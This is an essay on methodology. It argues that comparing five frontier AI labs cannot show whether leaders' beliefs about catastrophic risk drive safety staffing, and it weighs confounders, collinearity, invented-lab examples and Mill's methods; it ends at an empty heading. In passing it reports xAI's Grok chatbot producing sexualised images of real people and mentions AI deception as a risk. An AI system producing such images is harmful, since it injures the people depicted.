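# Why comparing a few AI labs cannot show whether leaders' beliefs set safety staffing, and how far process tracing helps

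## The question, the labs and the rival explanations

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Comparisons between them usually cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and sometimes one more. The labs differ in safety staffing, meaning the number or share of employees whose main work is making the lab's AI systems safe. Their leaders also differ in how they talk about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI could kill very large numbers of people or permanently escape human control.

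The difference in leaders' beliefs and the difference in safety staffing look related. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute also counts 46 Anthropic publications on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks between 2023 and May 2026, more than for any other company it grades, and 9 from Meta. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called deception by AI systems one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said that Meta focuses more on the risks it sees today. The obvious inference is that Amodei hires more safety researchers than Zuckerberg because he worries more about these risks.

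xAI fits this badly. Elon Musk, its head, told jurors in a 2026 trial that AI "could kill us all", yet the Future of Life Institute lists no safety publications from xAI and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. A defender of the inference could reply that Musk does not really believe it, or that a belief needs willing funders and recruits before it turns into a safety team. Both replies are reasonable. But both bring in something besides what the leader says, and whatever explains the missing team at xAI might equally explain the large one at Anthropic.

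If leaders' beliefs drive safety staffing, it matters a great deal who runs a lab. If funders or employees drive it, a change of leader might have little effect, but a change of investors or a wave of resignations might have a large one.

### Five explanations

Belief-driven allocation is the explanation that leaders' beliefs about risk cause them to hire more safety staff. A worried leader spends money on safety researchers that a less worried leader would spend on something else. For this to be true, the leader must actually hold the belief and have the power to make the decision.

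Under funder selection, investors or donors who care about risk back certain labs and so enable or require their safety staffing. They might attach conditions to their money or pick founders who already plan a large safety team. The leader may sincerely share the funders' worries, but this explanation differs from the others because it implies that the same leader, with different backers, would have ended up with a smaller safety team.

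The staff selection explanation is that employees, rather than leaders, drive safety staffing, because people who care about risk join certain labs, stay there and press for safety work. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted some top engineers, and gave the example of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. A move like that takes one safety researcher off OpenAI's count and adds one to Anthropic's, without either chief executive changing their mind. But if Leike went to Anthropic because of what its leaders believed, then their beliefs did affect its staffing, through reputation rather than the budget. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to find out why people moved as well as whether they did.

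Employees' views can also differ from their leaders'. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that political donations by OpenAI's workers diverged from their leadership's politics and aligned with Anthropic's. So a researcher cannot infer employees' views from their leader's.

Another possible explanation is reverse causation, in which staff or funders shape what leaders profess. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described elite researchers leading a revolt that was reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, quit with a public post calling for a pause in AI development. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the companies treated the post as a chance to draw attention to their safety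 efforts. If employee pressure often works like this, a lab with many safety researchers will tend to have a leader who talks about risk, and the staffing will have caused the talk.

The last explanation is a common cause, something earlier that produced both the belief and the staffing. Founders' backgrounds are the usual candidate. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described Anthropic as a company that the AI safety movement helped to create and that has since fallen out with the movement. Founders from such a circle bring both a worry about catastrophe and many contacts among safety researchers. If the contacts mostly explain the staffing, talking the founders out of their worry a year later would change what they say in interviews but leave the safety team much as it was.

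A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two can be correlated even if the supposed cause has no effect. Founders' backgrounds are a confounder if they shape both leaders' beliefs and hiring. Funders are another if they pay for safety staff and also influence who leads the lab or what that leader believes. A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case if the supposed cause had been different.

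Belief-driven allocation predicts that Anthropic would have a much smaller safety team if it had been founded with the same investors, recruits and professional contacts but a leader who was relaxed about catastrophe. Each of the other four explanations, taken alone, predicts that it would still have roughly the team it has. All five could be partly true, and several probably are, in which case the question is how much each one contributes.

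### Counting safety staff

The best-known headcount comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the staffing figures a rough estimate. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column, reports the figures second-hand. It gives about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It counts roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

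If those last two figures belong to the same tally, about 170 people are left for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, and OpenAI has more safety staff than either. Anthropic would then not rank first by number of safety staff, though it still might by share of its workforce. The tally also leaves out Meta, the only one of the five labs whose head has mostly played down the risk, so it lacks the contrast behind the tempting inference that leaders' beliefs set safety staffing.

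Mentat points to a deeper problem with the count, which comes with no definition of a safety role and no disclosed method. Alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points), content moderation and policy work are different jobs. A lab could double or halve its safety headcount by reclassifying one of them. An earlier figure used a narrower definition. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). That claim does not contradict the figure of 200, because the two count different people.

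The labs could disclose how many safety staff they have, but most have not. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked each company for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on its safety research teams, counting each person once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no number, and xAI did not return the survey. The institute had asked the same question for its *AI Safety Index* (2025), and OpenAI and Anthropic had also named teams without giving numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company outside the usual comparison, gave figures. In 2025 it listed its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, with 20 to 30 people. In 2026 it listed one "Safety Center" with ten or more. Z.ai may have cut its safety staff in between, or it may have changed which staff it counted.

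Safety's share of staff is also a difficult measure to interpret, because it depends on how fast the rest of the lab grows. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the labs' job postings, found that sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. If a lab with 100 safety staff among 1,000 employees grows to 150 among 3,000, it has 50 more safety staff but its safety share has halved. Whether its staffing reflects its leader's concern then depends on which measure one uses, and the hypothesis that leaders' beliefs drive staffing does not obviously imply either one.

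Publications can serve as a substitute for the missing headcounts. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins only in 2023. Finke gave the titles to a language model, which assigned each one a probability of being about safety, capabilities (making models more powerful) or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the chance that a new item concerned safety had changed over time. The share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, and the decline was robust enough that Finke thought a newcomer judging by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equal.

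Finke was frank about the weaknesses. The method treats a front-page blog post and an indexed research paper as equal units, the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, and Anthropic's safety work may have held steady while its product teams simply became more vocal. Commenters on Finke's cross-posted version added three objections, and these do not all push in the same direction:

- Many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the program had missed. This lowers Anthropic's measured share. If safety posts drifted to that blog over the years, it could also produce some of the decline.
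- Google DeepMind does a great deal of scientific research that has nothing to do with its language models and that it is free to publish. This lowers its measured share too.
- None of the labs publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. This raises the measured share everywhere, and by an unknown amount at each lab.

Finke accepted that the missing blog required a second version. The third objection is the hardest to address because the commenter argued that no public data would resolve it.

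The Future of Life Institute's list, a useful check on the Anthropic result, has 7 Anthropic safety publications for 2023, 11 for 2024 and 20 for 2025. The count nearly tripled over years in which Finke's share was falling. Both can be right, because the share falls if a lab publishes more safety research but increases its product news even faster. The ranking of labs also changes. Google DeepMind led the institute's list in 2023 with 13 publications, and OpenAI had 2. Whether Anthropic does the most safety work therefore depends on the year and the measure, and publication counts are at best a weak proxy for staffing.

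### What leaders profess, and what they believe

Beliefs are even harder to measure. Researchers can collect only a leader's professed beliefs about catastrophic AI risk, which may differ from what the leader thinks. The table gives each lab head's most recent statement in two 2026 compilations.

| Lab | Head | Most recent statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | September 2026: the most advanced American models are dangerous and need regulation and independent testing before release | ABC News |
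| OpenAI | Sam Altman | September 2026: the same position, in rare agreement with Anthropic | ABC News |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | 2026: would support a pause in frontier development, on condition that rivals stop too | Future of Life Institute |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 2024: deception by AI is a longer-term, theoretical risk; bioweapons are a sensible thing to worry about | Future of Life Institute |
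| xAI | Elon Musk | Spring 2026: AI could kill everyone | Future of Life Institute |

Judging by these statements, four of the five leaders are worried, and the fifth leader's statement is two years old. The leaders' beliefs, the supposed cause, therefore vary very little, even though staffing varies widely.

A leader's measured concern also depends on the date. Altman said in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. In 2023 he urged senators to bring in federal licensing and external audits. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and by September 2026 he was asking for regulation and testing before release. Someone scoring Altman's concern in 2025 would have given it a much lower score than someone scoring it in 2023 or 2026. Safety teams take time to build, so the researcher also has to decide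 which year's belief to compare with which year's staffing, and no available theory determines that choice.

The comparison also depends on whose beliefs count. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Google owns it, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. Meta's AI work now falls under Alexandr Wang, who before joining co-wrote a paper warning that rogue actors could use superintelligent systems to engineer bioweapons. Google and Meta are far apart if they are scored by Hassabis and Zuckerberg, but their order may well reverse if they are scored by Pichai and Wang.

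Even a well-dated statement from the right person is weak evidence of private belief, because leaders also have reasons to speak that are unrelated to what they think. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, at a time when both needed new capital before going public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the same ABC News story that talk of existential risk distracts from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French lab Mistral, has gone further, accusing large companies of exaggerating the danger to win regulations that lock out smaller rivals. Mistral is one of those smaller rivals, so Mensch also has a commercial interest in the debate.

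Professing concern can also hurt a lab. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic had warned investors its stance on safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulatory action. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a hoax. A statement is better evidence of sincerity when making it harms the speaker. But the same statement can please recruits and annoy the White House, and nobody has worked out which effect is larger for which lab.

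Public statements about danger also vary with the audience. Amodei was warning of danger in September 2026. In October Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that offers its shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the labs, read it closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down quite a lot. A researcher who coded beliefs from filings would therefore have different data from one who coded them from essays. The gap does not prove anyone insincere, because lawyers shape such filings while a chief executive shapes an essay.

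Errors in measuring leaders' beliefs are probably not random. A leader who wants to recruit safety researchers, or to raise money from investors who care about risk, has a reason to profess concern whatever they privately think. Professed belief would then rise and fall with safety staffing across the labs even if private belief had no effect. Random errors would do limited harm, because they usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

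### The argument against the comparison

Better data would help with some of this. The labs could publish headcounts under a shared definition, and a patient historian could piece together what each leader thought and when. But there is a case that the comparison would fail even with perfect measurements. It runs in four steps:

1. There are more possible causes of safety staffing than there are labs to compare.
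2. The causes occur together. A lab with a worried leader tends also to have worried funders, worried staff and founders from the same circles.
3. Nobody observes any lab's counterfactual, the safety team it would have had with a different leader and everything else the same.
4. So a comparison of five or six labs cannot separate belief-driven allocation from its rivals, even if one of them is the whole truth.

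Even with a long list of possible causes, comparing two labs would be informative if they were alike in everything except their leaders' beliefs. Anyone defending the comparison therefore has most reason to dispute the second premise, that no such pair exists. The third premise is true of every causal question. Doctors running a drug trial never see how a treated patient would have done untreated, but they assign the drug at random to hundreds of people, so that on average the two groups differ in nothing else. That remedy isn't available here, because there are only five labs and no one assigns leaders to them at random.

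## More possible causes than labs

The first premise is that safety staffing has more possible causes than there are labs to compare. Besides leaders' beliefs, at least nine causes are plausible, and each is a potential confounder:

- Founders from AI safety circles may bring a worry about catastrophe with them and already know the researchers they will hire.
- Early funders who fear catastrophe may back founders who say they fear it too, and then pay for safety research.
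- A legal form that commits the company to a public mission gives leaders a reason to talk about the mission and helps them defend safety spending to shareholders.
- A parent company may discourage its lab from alarming the public, and may employ safety staff who never appear in the lab's own count.
- An older lab has had longer to build a safety team, and its leaders took their first public positions when few people in business discussed AI catastrophe.
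- Customers such as banks and hospitals may prefer a supplier that sounds cautious, and may demand testing that takes safety staff to carry out.
- A large or fast-growing lab has more investors and officials to reassure, and its new sales staff reduce the share of employees who work on safety.
- A lab with very capable models sees dangerous behaviour early, which may frighten its leader and also give safety researchers more to do.
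- A lab that expects regulation may hire safety staff to comply with it and talk about risk in order to influence it.

Nobody has shown that all nine matter. A sceptic could strike out one or two, and someone else could add more.

Some of the nine traits may also be consequences of belief. A founder's worry might lead them to choose a mission-bound legal form, which might then protect the safety budget. A researcher who compared only labs with the same legal form would miss that part of belief's effect. But if the funders insisted on the legal form, a researcher who didn't control for it would attribute the funders' influence to belief. So the researcher needs to know how each trait came about before deciding whether to control for it, and a table of lab traits does not contain that information.

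### Six equations, nine unknowns

Suppose a researcher shortens the list by treating legal form and parent company as one cause, ownership, and size and model capability as another. Seven causes remain besides belief. The researcher scores six labs on all of them with perfect accuracy and assumes that the effects simply add up. For each lab:

safety share = a + b × belief + c₁ × cause 1 + … + c₇ × cause 7

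The intercept, a, is the safety share of a lab that scores zero on everything. The effect of belief is b, and c₁ to c₇ are the effects of the other causes. That makes nine unknowns but only six equations, one for each lab. Unless the equations contradict one another, infinitely many sets of effects fit them perfectly.

King, Keohane and Verba (1994), in *Designing Social Inquiry*, a widely used guide to research methods, call a design with more possible causes than cases indeterminate, meaning that researchers can learn virtually nothing from it about the causes they set out to test. (A design is also indeterminate if two causes always coincide.) In their simplest illustration, a single case scores 3 on one cause and 5 on another, and the outcome is 35, so 3b₁ + 5b₂ = 35, where b₁ and b₂ are the effects of the two causes. Effects of 10 and 1 solve this equation, but so do 5 and 4, or −10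 and 13, which would reverse the direction of the first cause's effect. King, Keohane and Verba also describe a study of three joint weapons projects with seven plausible reasons for success, and argue that describing the three projects in more detail would not help.

Six invented labs show the same problem with safety staffing.

| Invented lab | Worried leader | Founders from safety circles | Risk-minded funders | Mission-bound ownership | Safety share |
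|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 6% |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes | 6% |
| C | yes | no | yes | yes | 5% |
| D | no | yes | no | no | 4% |
| E | no | no | yes | no | 3% |
| F | no | no | no | yes | 3% |

On one account, every lab starts at 3%, a worried leader adds 2 percentage points, founders from safety circles add 1, and nothing else has any effect. On a second account, every lab starts at zero, the founders add 4 points, the funders add 3, the ownership adds 3, a worried leader subtracts 1, and the remaining four causes have no effect. Both accounts fit all six labs exactly. Lab A's 6%, for example, is 3 + 2 + 1 on the first account and 4 + 3 − 1 on the second. A board that wanted more safety staff would look for a worried leader if it believed the first account and avoid one if it believed the second.

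The two accounts can disagree because the leader's belief can be calculated from the other three traits. The number of those traits a lab has, minus one, is 1 for every lab with a worried leader and 0 for every other lab. An account can therefore shift credit from belief to the other traits and fit the data equally well. The scores in the table make the arithmetic unusually simple, but real scores would almost always allow the same shift. The intercept and the seven other causes supply eight adjustable numbers, and six are normally enough to reproduce any six belief scores.

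### Adding labs or removing causes

Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades, because there are few countries and even fewer revolutions. Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, described it as "many variables, small number of cases". A comparison with too few cases for statistical control is now called a small-N comparison. Collier (1993), in *The Comparative Method*, added that the ability to choose between explanations falls rapidly as the number of explanations approaches the number of cases, and there are already more possible explanations for safety staffing than there are labs to compare.

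Lijphart's most direct remedy is to add cases. Nine unknowns need at least nine labs, so a researcher might include Mistral, Z.ai and other Chinese companies. But a Chinese lab has a different government, different investors and a different pool of recruits, so adding one may also add unknowns. Adding labs may also change what the researcher is counting. Collier recounts the political scientist Giovanni Sartori's warning about "conceptual stretching", in which a concept loses some of its meaning as researchers apply it to more varied cases. Z.ai's 2025 figure for safety staff may be an example, because it included the company's post-training team.

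Lijphart also suggested comparing a country with itself at different times, while conceding that it is never really the same country. OpenAI in 2019, 2023 and 2026 could count as three cases with the same founders and founding year. Its size, customer base and model capability all grew over those years, so their effects are hard to separate. The effect of belief is a little easier to isolate, because Sam Altman's professed concern fell and then rose again while the company kept growing. But this still requires guessing how long staffing takes to respond to a change in belief.

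The other approach is to consider fewer causes. A researcher could merge founders' backgrounds, early funders and ownership into a single score for "safety-minded origins". That removes two unknowns, but it also merges explanations that the comparison was supposed to separate. Dropping a cause means assuming that its effect is zero. Seawright (2018) similarly argues in *Beyond Mill* that if researchers treat the remaining differences between two cases as minor, their comparison will persuade only readers who already think the chosen cause is the biggest.

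Cutting the possible causes to belief and four others would still leave too many to test with six labs. A regression with those five causes and an intercept would normally have exactly one solution, which would fit all six labs perfectly. But it would fit any staffing figures perfectly, even random ones, so the fit would be no evidence that the account was right.

This problem would be smaller if evidence from outside these labs showed that most of the nine causes barely matter, because a researcher could then justify leaving them out. Comparing the labs can't provide that evidence.

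### Random noise is a separate problem

In the equations, a lab's traits fully determine its safety staffing. Real staffing also depends on chance, such as whether a lab has one very good recruiter or a team leaves together. Chance could therefore produce a link between belief and staffing even without confounders.

A permutation test can check how easily chance alone would produce a link between leaders' worry and safety staffing. The researcher shuffles the labels "worried" and "unworried" among the labs and counts how often the result is at least as strong as the real pattern. There are 20 ways to label three of six labs as worried, and only one gives the strongest possible pattern, in which the three worried labs have the three largest safety shares. The smallest possible p-value (the probability of so strong a pattern by chance alone) is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, counting only patterns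 in the expected direction. The invented labs reach that limit, but comparing them still doesn't show whether a worried leader adds safety staff or removes them.

The real labs split less favourably, since four of the five usual lab heads say they are worried about AI risk and one, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, mostly does not. Even if Meta had the smallest safety team, there would be a one in five chance of that happening at random, so the p-value could not fall below 1/5. xAI's team is probably smaller than Meta's.

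Scoring belief on a finer scale still leaves wide uncertainty when there are only a few labs. Suppose belief and safety share have a correlation of 0.8 across six labs, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation with statistician Ronald Fisher's formula, which turns 0.8 into about 1.10. The standard error is 1/√(6 − 3), or about 0.58, so the 95% interval is 1.10 plus or minus 1.13. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, so the result is compatible with both no relationship and an almost perfect one. With 20 labs and the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.55 to 0.92.

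More labs would help with noise but would not remove confounding. Suppose a leader's belief score and a lab's safety share both depend only on how many safety researchers the founders know, with each extra contact raising the score by one point and the share by half a percentage point. Belief and safety share would then correlate perfectly in six labs or six thousand, even though belief had no effect on staffing.

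In a large randomised trial, other differences between the groups tend to balance out, but Seawright points out that they cannot when a group has only one member. If Zuckerberg is the only unworried leader, everything unusual about Meta, including its advertising business, also distinguishes labs with unworried leaders from labs with worried ones.

A defender of the comparison might reply that it includes every frontier lab, so sampling error is irrelevant. Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, make a related argument in defense of researchers who compare the histories of a few countries. These researchers want to explain particular outcomes and care less about average effects in a larger population. If they study every relevant case, the usual worry about selection bias (distortion from how cases are chosen) does not arise.

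This reply is partly right. The interval from −0.03 to 0.98 describes a larger population of labs, so its meaning is unclear if no such population exists. The permutation test is less affected, because it measures chance in how leaders are matched to labs. But six equations with nine unknowns have infinitely many solutions even if the six labs are not a sample from a larger population.

Mahoney and Terrie also write that, in this kind of research, leaving out an important variable is a major problem, and that researchers should eliminate measurement error completely if they can. A researcher who followed that advice would probably list more possible causes, and would struggle to measure safety staffing accurately enough. But Mahoney and Terrie do not expect comparison to be enough by itself. They describe process tracing, which tests rival explanations against detailed evidence from inside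 a single case, as this tradition's way of testing theories.

### Mill's methods

Many people who compare a handful of cases reason by elimination rather than with equations, often using two methods that the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in 1843. In the method of agreement, a researcher looks for the one circumstance shared by several cases with the same outcome. In the method of difference, the researcher compares a case that has the outcome with one that lacks it. If the two cases differ in only one other respect, that difference must be the cause or part of it. The tempting inference about Dario Amodei and Zuckerberg uses the method of difference loosely, treating belief as the difference that matters between Anthropic and Meta.

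Lijphart reports that Mill himself called the use of the method of difference in political science "completely out of the question", because no two cases would be similar enough. Kurzman (2025) reports in *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* that few social scientists had heard of Mill's methods in 1970, but that they were standard tools within a decade.

Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, argued that researchers who use Mill's methods on a few cases must assume that causes always produce their effects, that measurements contain no errors, that the outcome has only one cause, and that causes do not interact, meaning that one cause's effect does not depend on another. He argued that these assumptions rarely fit social life.

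These assumptions also fit the labs badly. If professed worry causes safety staffing, it does not always do so, as Elon Musk's xAI shows. Explaining xAI as an exception violates another assumption. If Musk is insincere, professed belief is an inaccurate measure of belief, and if worry increases safety staffing only when funders and recruits are willing, the causes interact.

Jukka Savolainen published a defence of Mill's methods in 1994, and Lieberson replied the same year. The methods are easiest to defend when researchers use them to rule things out, because a single counterexample can refute a claim that something always happens. If Musk means what he says, xAI alone refutes the claim that a worried leader always builds a safety team. But few people believe that claim. The more plausible claim is that worry makes a larger team more likely, and one exception cannot refute that.

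Lijphart warned against giving too much weight to single exceptions and admitted he had made this mistake himself. He had argued against a theory linking many-party systems to political instability by citing one stable country with six parties, the Netherlands between the wars. So xAI should somewhat lower confidence that leaders' beliefs set safety staffing, but it does not disprove the claim.

Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, showed that evidence against the claim that a cause always produces an effect can still support the claim that it makes the effect more likely. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign threats helped to cause social revolutions. Barbara Geddes checked this against Latin American history and found seven serious military defeats with no revolution afterwards, two revolutions with no recent defeat, and one defeat, Bolivia's in 1935, that a revolution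 followed within 20 years. Geddes concluded that the evidence went against Skocpol, and it does if defeat must always lead to revolution. Sekhon compared the rates instead. A revolution followed one defeat in eight, but occurred in only about one in 18 of the 20-year periods without a defeat. This gives some support to the weaker claim that defeat makes revolution more likely.

For the labs, the equivalent comparison is between the share of worried leaders who have a substantial safety team and the share of unworried leaders who do. The first share is perhaps three out of four. The second is based on Meta alone, so it can only be zero or one, depending on how the researcher defines "substantial".

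Even with more accurate proportions, two things could be correlated because they share a cause. Sekhon notes that a weak state may be more likely both to be attacked and to have a revolution, in which case the attack need not have caused the revolution. Similarly, founders' backgrounds could influence both leaders' beliefs and safety staffing, even if the beliefs don't affect the staffing.

Lijphart thought Mill's requirement that two cases differ in only one respect was too strict. Researchers will never find such a pair, but they can look for cases that are similar in most of the ways that matter. Seawright tested this approach by comparing two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard. Koch was far more open about his politics. One explanation is that Menard owned a chain of home-improvement shops that customers could boycott, while Koch's companies sold mainly to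 other businesses. The two men shared a country, a class, many political views and some social circles. But they also differed in family background, home city and philanthropy, and Seawright saw no way to establish that these differences were unimportant or cancelled out. Anthropic and Meta differ in founders, funders, ownership, age, customers and size, which makes them a much worse match than Koch and Menard.

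## Lab traits that occur together

The second premise is that the possible causes of safety staffing occur together, and that a lab with a worried leader also tends to have worried funders and founders from AI safety circles. If so, comparing labs cannot separate the effects of these causes, even if only two of them matter, and adding more labs of the same kinds does not help.

The table lists six traits of the five usual labs as of late 2026. The first row summarises the statements already quoted from each lab's head. Elon Musk has since repeated his, telling a podcast in September that the danger was "very significant at this point" (Legum, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, 2026). The rows on founders and funders need more judgement. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who has warned about AI for many years, was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million when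 it was a nonprofit (Legum, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, 2026). xAI is harder to classify because the worried person behind it is Musk himself rather than an outside backer.

| Trait | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head warns of catastrophe | yes | yes | yes | yes | mostly no |
| Founders from AI safety circles | yes | some | some | mostly no | no |
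| Early funders worried about catastrophe | yes | yes | yes | debatable | no |
| Mission-bound legal form | yes, with an outside trust | yes, a nonprofit with a for-profit arm | no | no | no |
| Parent company | none | none | Google | SpaceX | Meta |
| Main customers | businesses | consumers and businesses | users of Google's products | users of Grok and X | social media users and advertisers |

If Musk counts as xAI's early funder, the rows for worried heads and worried funders are identical. The rows for legal form and parent company also match, because the two labs with mission-bound legal forms are the only two without a parent company.

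### When two causes coincide

Suppose that only leaders' beliefs and early funders affect safety staffing, and that their effects add up:

safety share = a + b × belief + f × funders

Here b is the effect of a worried leader and f is the effect of worried funders. If every lab has both or neither (perfect collinearity), the equation reduces to a + (b + f) × belief. If labs with both average 5% and labs with neither average 1%, then b + f is 4 percentage points, but belief could account for all 4 or none of them. It could also add 10 while the funders subtract 6. Another thousand labs of the same two kinds would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not show how to divide it between belief and funders.

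A single lab with only one of the two traits, a worried head or worried funders, lets a researcher estimate their effects separately. xAI is such a lab if Musk does not count as a worried funder, because it then has a worried head but no worried funders. Suppose xAI and Meta each have a safety share of 1% and the other three labs average 5%. The estimated effect of belief is xAI's share minus Meta's, or zero. The estimated effect of funders is the other three labs' average minus xAI's share, or 4 points. But if Musk does count as a funder, xAI has both traits, like the other three labs, and the researcher can estimate only the combined effect. That is the four labs' average of 4% minus Meta's 1%, or 3 points.

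The answer therefore depends on how the researcher classifies one lab. Even if everyone agreed on the classification, the researcher would mistake anything else that keeps xAI's safety team small for the effect of lacking worried funders.

The calculation also relies on the assumption that belief has the same effect in labs with and without worried funders. It measures that effect by comparing xAI with Meta, neither of which has worried funders on that classification. Checking the assumption would require a lab with worried funders and an unworried head, and none of the five fits. The labs therefore lack overlap, the condition that cases alike in their other traits differ in the supposed cause.

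### Types of lab that do not exist

Ragin's *The Challenge of Small (and Medium) N Research* illustrates the problem with 19 countries. Six have strong unions, strong left-wing parties and a generous welfare state. Eight have strong unions but no strong left-wing party, five have neither, and none of these 13 has a generous welfare state. Strong left-wing parties and generous welfare states always occur together in this sample. But no country has a strong left-wing party without strong unions, so nobody can tell whether such a party would be enough without them.

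Nineteen cases would normally be enough for two causes, but the lab comparison has far fewer cases per trait. Six traits, each scored yes or no, give 2⁶ = 64 possible types of lab, so five labs leave at least 59 types without a case. Ragin calls this limited diversity and considers it characteristic of research on naturally occurring social phenomena. He gives the example of Olav Stokke's study of when public shaming changes behaviour under international agreements, which had five possible causes and covered eight of the 32 possible combinations.

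Ragin proposes using background knowledge to reason about the missing combinations. In some of Stokke's cases, shaming worked even though the target had not broken an explicit commitment. It would surely also have worked if the target had broken one, so a researcher can fill in that combination without much risk. Ragin calls this an "easy" counterfactual.

The missing types of lab are not so easy to fill in. Someone who favours funder selection will expect a lab with worried funders and an unworried head to have a large safety team, while someone who favours belief-driven allocation will not. Filling the gap from background knowledge would therefore assume the answer that the comparison was supposed to provide. Regression also fills such gaps by making assumptions, such as that effects simply add up, and Ragin complains that the people using it usually don't see them.

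### xAI and Google DeepMind

Some labs lack the usual combination of traits, and they are the most informative cases. In 2025 xAI had almost no safety team, although its head had warned of catastrophe. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of that year. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

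If Musk is sincere, worry about AI is not enough to produce a large safety team. Leaders' beliefs could still determine safety staffing, because a leader may fear AI and still think little of safety teams. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* cites a former employee who said that Musk viewed safety measures as censorship. To hire safety researchers out of worry, a leader must believe both that catastrophe is a real risk and that such researchers reduce it. None of the statements used to score the five lab heads covers the second belief, so a researcher could score Musk's worry correctly and still predict the wrong staffing.

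xAI is also awkward for the idea that employees drive safety staffing. Devin Kim, a former engineer there, alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly complained about safety and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leadership. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the suit. If he is right, pressure from staff is not sufficient either, at least when managers resist it.

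In December three senior xAI employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. Nolan (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety, followed in February. The next day Musk reorganised the company into four core areas, and Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) does not list safety among them. Departures like these can shrink a safety team directly, which fits staff selection, but if people left because of Musk's priorities, he caused the loss.

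xAI's safety hiring did pick up in early 2026. Grok, its chatbot, had produced a wave of sexualised images of real people, and authorities in California, Britain and the European Union had opened investigations. Siddiqui and colleagues found that xAI then tried to recruit more people to its safety team. Musk had been warning of catastrophe for years, so the scandal is a better explanation for the timing than a change in his beliefs. One of the new jobs involved detecting abuse, spam and threats to child safety, however, and whoever filled it might not count as safety staff under a definition limited to catastrophic risks.

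xAI therefore rules out some simple claims about what is sufficient. It leaves open whether a worried leader is necessary for a large team, and whether worry has an effect when funders and recruits are willing.

Google DeepMind has founders who worry about AI risk and a parent company listed on the stock market. It led the Future of Life Institute's count of safety publications in 2023, so a lab can do a lot of safety research without a mission-bound legal form or independence from shareholders. Meta, like Google DeepMind's parent, is a large listed company that earns most of its revenue from advertising. By the institute's count, Google DeepMind published more safety research in 2023 than Meta did in more than three years. A listed parent cannot explain that gap, because both labs have one.

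Google DeepMind and Meta are about the closest the five labs come to a comparison that holds an important trait constant. But they still differ in their heads' professed concern, their founders' backgrounds and their early funders, and all three differences favour Google DeepMind. Comparing them therefore removes one rival explanation but cannot separate the effects of these three traits.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

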